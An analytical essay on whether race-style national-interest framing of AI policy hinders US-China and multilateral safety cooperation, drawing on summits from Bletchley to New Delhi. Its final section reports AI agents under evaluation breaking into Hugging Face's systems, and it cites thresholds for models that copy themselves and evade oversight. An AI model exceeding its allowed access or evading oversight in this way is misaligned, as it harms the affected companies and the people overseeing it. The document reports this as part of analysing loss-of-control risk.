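# Does a national-interest framing of AI policy undermine international safety cooperation? Evidence from AI, nuclear, biological and climate diplomacy

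## What exactly is being claimed, and what would count as evidence?

A national-interest framing presents AI policy chiefly as a matter of one country's security, wealth or standing relative to others. Governments increasingly talk about AI this way, but many of the dangers cross borders. Some come from people misusing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, for example to attack computer networks. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. A country that handles these dangers well can still suffer when another handles them badly, so there is a case for safety cooperation, meaning joint action by states to reduce them. Critics of national-interest framing think it makes such cooperation harder. Defenders reply that states cooperate only when it serves them, so national interest is the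 right place to start.

American policy in 2026 offers evidence for both sides. In February Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). In September the same administration agreed with China to set up an incident channel, a line through which one government warns another of a serious AI-related event (Associated Press (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News). Less than three weeks earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, took the remark as a sign of American worry that Beijing was catching up. Either there would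 have been more cooperation without the talk of winning, or the talk made little difference.

### A framing is not the rivalry it describes

A national interest is whatever a government takes to be good for its own country. Every government has some, including governments that talk mostly about humanity. National-interest framing is a choice of emphasis, and it need not imply that anyone loses. Most of the Delhi speech was of this kind. Kratsios asked each delegation to build AI "on behalf of your own nation and your own people" and urged them to pursue sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that a country owns or controls itself. (In this version, a country gets there by adopting the best available technology, preferably American, while its own companies catch up.)

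Race framing is the stronger form, and treats AI as a contest with a winner and losers. The two framings often appear together. The same speech described the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan as "a strategy for winning the AI race".

Securitisation is a stronger framing still. It presents an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. The term comes from the Copenhagen School of security studies, and its standard statement is Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998), which treats security as something that people in authority do with words. *Securitization (Copenhagen School)* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2025) explains the theory as follows. An actor such as a minister declares that something with a claim to survive, usually the state, faces an existential threat, and asks for measures outside the normal rules. The declaration alone is only a "securitising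 move", which succeeds when the relevant audience accepts both the threat and the need for the measures.

That last condition matters for AI because a dramatic speech is easy to mistake for a change in politics. Bessent also said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, which is a very clear securitising move. But ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026), which carried the remark, also reported that American state lawmakers were introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace, so at least one audience had not accepted that the race justified setting normal politics aside.

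Whether securitisation sets states against each other depends on what the speaker names as the threat. Naming China will probably lead to exceptional measures such as export controls, while naming loss of control over AI could lead to exceptional cooperation. Some critics of the Copenhagen School make a similar argument about climate change, which they think governments should securitise to mobilise enough resources.

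All of these are descriptions of a rivalry, and they can fit it well or badly. In the rivalry itself, two states have conflicting aims, and each can gain military or economic power from AI at the other's expense. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars compare AI with nuclear weapons, reports that most of them would not call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon system. They do think that an AI race could include an arms race in military applications. So "arms race" may be roughly right about autonomous weapons and quite wrong about medical software, and a politician who uses the phrase for both is going beyond a description of the rivalry.

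People also use the framing for purposes that have little to do with the other country. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents its use as an argument against domestic regulation in the United States. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, announced a 2025 Senate hearing on "Winning the AI Race" by saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". He was addressing Americans, and if his argument affects cooperation with China at all, it probably does so indirectly, by leaving the United States with fewer safety rules of its own to offer in a negotiation.

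### Five steps of safety cooperation

"Cooperation" can mean anything from a seminar to an inspection regime, and much of the disagreement about framing arises because people mean different things by it. This section splits cooperation into five steps, in rough order of difficulty.

1. Exchanging information. Governments tell each other how they assess risks and test models. Bessent said in November 2026 that Washington expected to trade best practices with Beijing for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
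2. Warning of incidents. Governments tell each other when something has gone wrong, as the United States and China have agreed to do through their incident channel.
3. Common testing standards. Governments agree on what to test for and what counts as a failure, so that a result from one country means something in another. This work falls to AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models (the British and American ones have since changed their names). Several countries launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024.
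4. Mutual limits. Each side promises not to do something. After the Trump–Xi meeting of November 2026, Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
5. Verified limits. Each side promises not to do something and lets the other check. Verification is the means by which the parties do the checking. No agreement between states on frontier AI had got this far by December 2026. A proposal of this kind might cap the computing power that goes into training a single model and admit inspectors to large data centres.

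The order reflects what a government gives up. Exchanging testing methods means giving up some secrecy. Issuing a warning causes some embarrassment and perhaps reveals a weakness. A common standard ties the government's regulators to someone else's definitions, a limit takes away an option, and verification lets a rival look inside facilities the rival very much wants to see.

The order is only rough, though, since the subject matter counts as well as the step. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Singer et al., 2025) asks whether working together on each area of safety research would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research into verification mechanisms and shared protocols might be suitable for rivals. Research on how to check a limit is much less sensitive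 than submitting to the check, so rivals may be able to work together on verification even though verified limits are the hardest thing to agree on.

A mutual limit may also ban only what neither side wanted to do. The promise about military AI is such a limit if neither army wanted to hand the decision to AI in the first place. In Bessent's account, the promise covers "major military actions", and the report mentions no definition of "major" and no way to check compliance. An agreement like this is still useful because it gives each side a standard to hold the other to, but it shouldn't count as strong evidence that rivals will give up things they want to do.

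### The critics' claim in its strong form

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing makes one of the clearest cases against race framing. Xiao argues that the framing "is not merely rhetorical", because it changes what policymakers, companies and the public do.

The argument relies on three mechanisms. The first is haste. When people see a technology as a contest to be won, "speed becomes the priority". Developers and governments then disclose less, sharing information with the other side becomes "politically sensitive", and joint work on reducing risks gets less attention. The second is suspicion abroad. If one side's gain must be the other's loss, each government will tend to read even the other's precautions as strategic moves. The third is domestic politics. A leader who has told voters that the country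 is in a race cannot easily propose joint work without seeming to concede an advantage. Xiao thinks these effects are self-reinforcing, and that AI makes them more dangerous because a malfunctioning system can look like a deliberate attack. Two governments that already expect the worst of each other may respond before finding out which it was.

Xiao claims that the same two countries would cooperate more if their leaders described the situation differently, even if their chips, armies and conflicts of interest stayed the same. This is a causal claim about words, and it goes further than saying that rivalry is bad for cooperation, which hardly anyone disputes.

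Other critics object mainly that the description is false. Max Scott, a former US diplomat, argues that the space race had milestones such as reaching orbit or landing on the moon, while AI progress is continuous, with no finish line, and any lead may be short-lived (Scott, *Beyond the Space Race*). He may well be right, but this is little evidence about cooperation. Scott also observes that the space race helped bring about international agreements, including the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which counts against the view that race framing and agreement exclude each other.

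Xiao's essay describes mechanisms but gives no cases, such as a joint project that officials dropped because of race language. Xiao also works at a Chinese institution, and Beijing would benefit if Washington focused less on staying ahead and relaxed its limits on chip sales. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from other sources. Xiao's position is also more moderate than the strong claim, since he accepts that competition and cooperation can coexist. He recommends small practical steps, including exchanges on safety evaluation and a mechanism for communicating about incidents. By November 2026 the two governments had put both on their agenda, while American officials were still talking about a race.

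### Three hypotheses

The strong claim has two serious competitors. Most of the facts people cite in this debate fit more than one of the three, so it helps to set out what each predicts before looking at the record.

The framing hypothesis, which is Xiao's claim, is that the framing itself reduces cooperation. If it is right, cooperation should fall after leaders adopt race language, even when nothing else about the relationship has changed. People who read about AI as a race should support joint safety work less than people who read the same facts in neutral words. Records of negotiations should show officials dropping proposals for fear of looking weak, or dismissing the other side's proposals because of its rhetoric. The main evidence against the hypothesis would be cooperation that grows just as readily under race language as without it. The events of September 2026 are weak evidence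 of that kind, because an incident channel is among the least demanding steps and nobody knows what the two governments would have agreed to in a calmer year.

According to the rivalry hypothesis, conflicting aims between two powerful states cause both the talk of a race and the reluctance to share anything. The talk doesn't cause the reluctance, so changing the language would not change cooperation. Both should instead follow events such as a closing capability gap or a military crisis, and a new government that uses softer language but faces the same problems should reach about the same agreements. Evidence against the hypothesis would be cooperation that changes when only the language has changed. For example, if a government adopts race language about China and then also pulls back from safety work with friendly countries, rivalry with those countries can't be the explanation. The Delhi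 summit is hard to interpret on this point. The United States rejected global governance in front of many friendly governments, but it also endorsed the summit's declaration alongside 91 countries and international organisations, including China, after declining to join the equivalent statement in Paris a year earlier (Brookings, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*).

Officials' statements about their own motives seldom show which of these two hypotheses is right. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, The Straits Times reported. Supporters of the framing hypothesis can argue that he sees safety rules as handicaps because he thinks of AI as a race, while supporters of the rivalry hypothesis can argue that he has recognized that some safety rules really would slow American companies down.

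The selective hypothesis is that national interest supports some steps and blocks others. If so, governments will cooperate where both gain regardless of who is ahead, and refuse where they might lose the lead by cooperating. The same official should be able to defend both positions in one interview, as Bessent did in May 2026, during an earlier summit in Beijing. He said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and that this lead was the reason China wanted to discuss guardrails at all. He also described a planned protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" away from the most powerful models (Lawder (2026), *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The United States combined the two positions again in November, when the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on the Monday and, by the Friday, Bessent was presenting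 the promise about military AI as a major achievement of the trip.

Two patterns would count against the selective hypothesis. The first is that all five steps advance and retreat together as the language softens and hardens, which would suggest that the general mood matters more than any calculation about particular steps. The second is that governments refuse cooperation that would require little of them and plainly benefit both sides.

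The word "plainly" makes the hypothesis hard to test, because an observer can always say afterwards that an agreement served two states' interests if they signed it and didn't if they refused. The hypothesis then fits either outcome, so it predicts nothing. Testing it requires saying in advance which steps serve whose interests, and the questions that Singer and co-authors ask about capabilities, secrets and opportunities for harm are a reasonable way to do that.

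Researchers also disagree about how much cooperation self-interest could support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that it could take countries as far as a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the overall incentives already favour international cooperation, with limited, agreed verification, provided the leading states come to understand the risks of a race.

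That proviso makes framing relevant again, because what a government takes to be in its interest depends on how bad it thinks coming second would be, compared with how bad an accident would be for everyone. If years of race language have raised the first estimate or lowered the second, then the selective hypothesis and the framing hypothesis are both partly true, and a government may turn down an agreement that would have served its interest. Showing this would take evidence that officials' estimates of the danger change with the rhetoric around them, and not only with their own testers' findings.

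## How did AI policy come to be described as a national race?

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. American fears of losing an AI race to China began that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 investigation of who spread those fears. Parts of the plan read like a reason for them. The State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and wants China to build a "first-mover advantage" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan set goals for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

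Most of the plan is about other things, including uses for AI in farming, hospitals, courts, elder care and policing. It acknowledges that China lags behind developed countries in core algorithms, high-end chips and basic theory. It also presents itself as a response to the major developed countries, which it says already treat AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security. This is a strongly competitive national-interest framing, but the goal of being the main innovation centre is about rank, and one country can come first without the others losing everything.

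By 2021, the United States and China were each citing the other's AI plans to justify their own. That year, the leaders of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel of 15 technologists, executives and security specialists, wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, made the statement in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, where they also cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade.

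NSCAI's *Final Report*, one of the founding documents of American race framing, also contained proposals for safety cooperation. The commissioners had a limited idea of winning. They wrote that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon", and they asked for a lead over China of at least two generations in microchips. They also wanted Washington to seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to talk with competitors about how AI might make a crisis less stable. Jodi Xu Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that they thought the United States could compete without ending joint AI research with China.

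### One race, two ways of winning

Eighteen months later, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan said the United States had followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The following month the Biden administration restricted China's access to those chips.

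This change probably matters for cooperation. A government that wants to be two generations ahead can reach its goal and then bargain, but one that wants the largest possible lead can never reach its goal and will count any Chinese progress as a loss.

Transformer attributes the Biden strategy partly to beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. On this view, AGI would arrive soon and improve quickly, and the first country to have it would permanently dominate the rest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". Under this doctrine, AI takes over AI research, which speeds up the leader's progress so that even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences, perhaps good enough to neutralise an opponent's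 nuclear forces, and can stop every other AI programme by threat or by force. The doctrine also assumes that the leader stays in control of its own AI.

If this doctrine drove American policy, it probably did so more in the later Biden years than in 2022. Sullivan's speech contains nothing about AGI. He talked about economic strength, military modernisation and the sanctions on Russia, which had forced the Russian army to use chips from dishwashers. By Transformer's own account, AGI became a major concern in the administration after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the chip controls. (Some of the people behind the controls had thought about such things earlier. Jason Matheny, for one, had researched existential risk at Oxford.)

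President Trump continued to describe AI policy as a race but changed what winning meant. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It also promises to win "just like we won the space race", a comparison the commission had rejected.

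Winning this version of the race means something close to gaining market share. The plan proposes exporting the whole American "technology stack", from chips to applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American alliance, on the expectation that countries that can't get it will turn to rivals. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction.

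If the race doesn't end with AGI, there is less reason to keep chips from China, and Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. In 2025 the administration decided to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, which angered national security experts in Washington, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). It later allowed conditional sales of the more powerful H200. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the H200 decision as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture either.

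The two administrations overlapped more than this suggests. The Action Plan also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for new controls on parts of chipmaking machines. It even includes safety testing, in which the government would evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The stated reason is national advantage, since dangers in American models are likely to show what adversaries will soon possess. The plan is much less favorable to international rule-making. It criticizes "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct from bodies such as the United Nations, and tells American diplomats to counter authoritarian influence there.

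Race framing therefore doesn't settle policy, because officials also have to decide what winning means. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* makes the same distinction between military and economic victory. Guarding frontier systems closely makes much more sense for a government preparing for a war fought with AI than for one that wants the world to buy its products. The same race language accompanied different instructions in 2023 and 2025, which complicates any test of the framing hypothesis.

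### Who promoted the race, and what they stood to gain

Some of the people who told Washington that the United States was in an AI race with China benefited financially from that message. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, warned a congressional subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI by three to one. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. The day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Both cases come from Transformer's investigation.

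OpenAI has used the argument longest. In 2017 its co-founder Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every proposal to it, including looser copyright rules for training data.

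Other companies cited the race to oppose regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws ran advertisements on the same theme, according to Lawfare.

The industry disagreed about what the race required. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology. Each position suited the company's business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

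The commission also included people from companies with a commercial interest in AI, among them Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz of Oracle. It recommended raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* records that two commissioners, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, abstained from two chapters over perceived conflicts of interest.

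Transformer discloses its own ties to this history. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded two research organisations, CSET and RAND, that the article describes as influences on Biden's chip policy, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The article deserves some credit for criticising its funder's grantees. Its ties to other critics of the race are a bigger problem. It draws on a paper that its author wrote with Transformer's editor and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the best-known critic of the race narrative, so it shouldn't count as separate support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's views.

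A motive also explains only why someone would repeat a claim, and the claim may still be true. Sullivan, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", so that civilian breakthroughs flow directly to its security services and armed forces. He may overstate how smoothly this works, but China's own 2017 plan has a section on "military-civilian integration", which asks for the rapid transfer of AI into national defence, including command and decision-making. An American official who worries that a Chinese commercial advance will end up in the Chinese army is worrying about Beijing's stated policy. (The American plan has a section on military adoption too, and Chinese officials can presumably read it.)

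### Is China running the same race?

China certainly competes in AI, but it is much less clear that it is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence before the United States, and its main policy documents suggest that it isn't. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither. The initiative aims to spread AI through the country's industries to boost growth and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, goes slightly further and promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", without committing to a particular approach. Beijing also has not moved to centralise the country's computing power, a step that an American-style state-led AGI project would need.

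Chinese company leaders are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, and Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. But these companies have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. There is also less agreement about how to reach AGI. Some prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, believe that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world, so they see less point in building ever-larger language models.

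Chinese companies' low spending is weak evidence that they have little ambition to build AGI, because a company that wanted AGI as badly as OpenAI does would still have trouble getting the chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI through industry suits China's strong manufacturing base and plentiful industrial data. Supporters of the chip controls could reply that China is focusing on industrial uses because the controls kept it from competing to build AGI.

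In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China was not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The works they cite in support are from April 2026 or earlier, so the judgment is less current than it looks. Beijing's agreements with Washington that autumn, on an incident channel and on human involvement in military decisions, don't show whether China is racing, because a government that was racing but feared accidents would also have reason to make them.

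### The "dangerous fiction" argument and its critics

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, has worried about race rhetoric for years. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the risks of describing AI development as a race as well as those of a real race, including cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. His later paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, argued that the race narrative was also largely false.

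He disputes the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to gain lasting dominance. He describes this story as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim is compatible with ordinary competition over AI. He also finds it plausible that a leading country could at some point make its advantage permanent, but he disputes that China is acting on that belief. He thinks the fiction is dangerous because it could come true, as Chinese leaders who hear that America is racing for permanent dominance have a good reason to start racing themselves.

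Some writers describe the facts differently. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* says that Washington and Beijing both know AGI is unsafe, but that each is more afraid of the other getting it first. This is right only if Chinese leaders believe that AGI is close and decisive, and the AI+ Initiative and the five-year plan give little sign that they do. Public documents can't rule out a secret programme, though, because a government wouldn't advertise one in a five-year plan.

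*Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, poses a more serious challenge, though it isn't a reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh. It holds that the competition for AI dominance is "unavoidably already underway", whatever anyone calls it, and favors winning partly for safety reasons. If an uncooperative China had nearly equal capabilities, the report argues, the two countries would lower each other's standards, so a large American lead is safer than parity. This argument depends on China being uncooperative, though not on its pursuing superintelligence. Yet CNAS itself rates the potential for bilateral cooperation on catastrophic risks as medium-low, higher than for military norms, state power or bioethics.

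Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument works well against the dominance doctrine and against the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. It is much weaker against the Action Plan, which mostly describes a contest over exports, standards and industrial strength. China is in that contest, and said so in 2017. But American leaders move between these two versions of the race without warning. By September 2026 Trump was declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds much closer to the dominance doctrine than to a contest over exports.

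## What has happened to multilateral AI safety efforts since 2023?

Governments have held four large AI summits since November 2023. The number of countries endorsing the closing text has tripled, while safety promises have nearly disappeared from it. The summits help test whether a national-interest framing undermines safety cooperation because the United States attended all four, first under Biden and then under Trump, and competed with China throughout.

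Press reports give different numbers of signatories, so the table uses the lists that governments published. None of the texts is legally binding.

| Text | Signatories | US | China | UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
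| Paris Statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Washington and Beijing both signed only the first text and the last.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain called the first AI summit to discuss the technology's dangers. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories agreed that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. But they resolved only to identify shared risks, study them together and develop national policies, which could differ from country to country. The declaration did not require any government to test models or hold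 them back.

Some results followed quickly. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain had launched the world's first AI safety institute, and that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, would lead an international report on the state of the science. But although four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to allow testing of their systems before release, three had not given the British institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

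The Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration just over a year after Sullivan had called for the largest possible lead in advanced chips. That goal didn't stop the administration from signing a safety text with China, at least at this level of commitment.

The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises of the series, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without mitigation. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, and one that could copy itself without permission and evade human oversight. They wanted proposals ready to consider before the next summit, in France. They also planned to have their AI safety institutes share test data and work together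 on testing guidelines, while the smaller group of leaders declared a "shared ambition" to connect the institutes in a network.

Agreed thresholds would have been a start on common testing standards, the third of the five steps. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) records that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement. The Chinese company Zhipu went further than its government. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that it was among the 16 AI companies that promised in Seoul to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure their models' risks.

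By February 2025, many of the companies had kept that promise and the institutes had launched their network. Bengio's team had also published its first full report, shortly before the Paris summit. But the text that governments signed in Paris contains no thresholds.

### Paris: two refusals

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and changed its purpose. Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries. France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries and used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment. President Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

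The closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and the public interest. It praises the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "notes" the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk it explicitly names is to "information integrity", and it does not mention frontier AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

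The British government complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied following Washington. "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest", a spokesperson said (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). If that explanation was sincere, Britain wanted more from a multilateral text on the dangers of AI because of its national interest, the opposite of what critics of the national-interest framing would expect.

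There are reasons to doubt it, though. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with in the statement. A British industry group welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Britain also signed other agreements at the same summit, including one on cybersecurity, so it hadn't rejected the summit as a whole.

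The United States gave no official reason. CSIS reports that American officials objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Those objections have little to do with safety, which the text barely covered. But Vice President JD Vance criticized the focus on safety in his speech to the summit, saying that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He said it would be won "by building", from power plants to chip factories. He also warned other countries that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported.

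This speech is some of the best evidence for the framing hypothesis. Vance presented concern about safety as a way to lose a race, and many of his listeners represented American allies. Rivalry with China doesn't obviously explain why he would say this to France or Canada. But the United States has conflicts of interest with its allies too. Vance attacked the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection law, which he thought harmed American companies. A government defending those companies from European regulators could have given much the same speech without mentioning a race, though it would probably have needed another reason to dismiss safety concerns along with regulation.

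By the end of the day, several other participants in the Bletchley process had also refused to sign, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. The published lists show that Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which were all at Bletchley, did not sign in Paris.

### New Delhi: why the United States came back

A year later, the Trump administration endorsed a summit declaration in the same week that Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. The declaration's wording makes the two positions easier to reconcile. The version published by the AI Impact Summit (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". The closest it comes is a passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", which recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures".

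The Delhi signatories created no obligations or new authority. They took note of projects such as a charter for spreading AI more widely and a shared collection of testing tools, the Trusted AI Commons. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on governing AI, but the Delhi text mentions neither. The Delhi text also discusses AI's demands on energy and natural resources, so environmental language alone probably did not keep the United States from signing in Paris.

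Brookings suggests that the endorsement may reveal some openness to voluntary cooperation, even as the administration rejects binding rules and new international bodies. That seems right, but agreeing to this declaration required almost no cooperation. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. (Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the others, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).)

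India had its own reasons for wanting a text like this. Modi's government presented AI as a source of growth and public services, and the summit was partly a trade fair. Perrigo (2026) reported in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the companies' new "frontier AI commitments" were about sharing data on how people use AI and improving AI in under-represented languages. China was almost absent from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, but it is listed as an endorser.

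### The institutes and the science report

The work that began at Bletchley continued between summits, under different names. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or help build weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later in 2025. The Commerce Department told it to test for national security risks, assess foreign AI systems, and guard American technology against burdensome regulation by other governments.

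These changes narrowed the institutes' work but kept much of the work that matters for frontier AI. Cyberattacks and biological weapons were already among the main concerns at Bletchley, and even a government that cares only about its own citizens has good reason to test for them. A national-interest framing may therefore have protected this work from an administration that disliked the word "safety". The third American task is more of a problem for cooperation, because an institute told to resist foreign regulation is harder for other countries to work with on common standards.

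CAISI was still convening the international network of institutes in March 2026, according to Brookings. At the Delhi summit, it also took on a new international initiative to develop secure, compatible standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the initiative alongside new financing and other measures to sell American technology abroad. A standard written to help exports could still make agents safer, but the people writing it will consider whether customers accept it before they consider whether rival countries will.

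The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the work Bengio was assigned at Bletchley, is probably the summits' most durable product. More than a hundred people worked on the first full edition. The next edition, which Bengio presented in New Delhi, covers evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and practical measures such as dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises in advance to take a given precaution if a model is found to have a given ability. Governments had stopped writing about thresholds in their declarations by then, so the idea survived mainly among scientists and companies.

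### New York, Shanghai and Miami

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to open in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's central difficulty as being that policymakers need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

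In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined a breach from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping the breach gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents, and that a local failure could spread across borders. Its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". This comes close to treating loss of control itself as a security threat, which could help cooperation.

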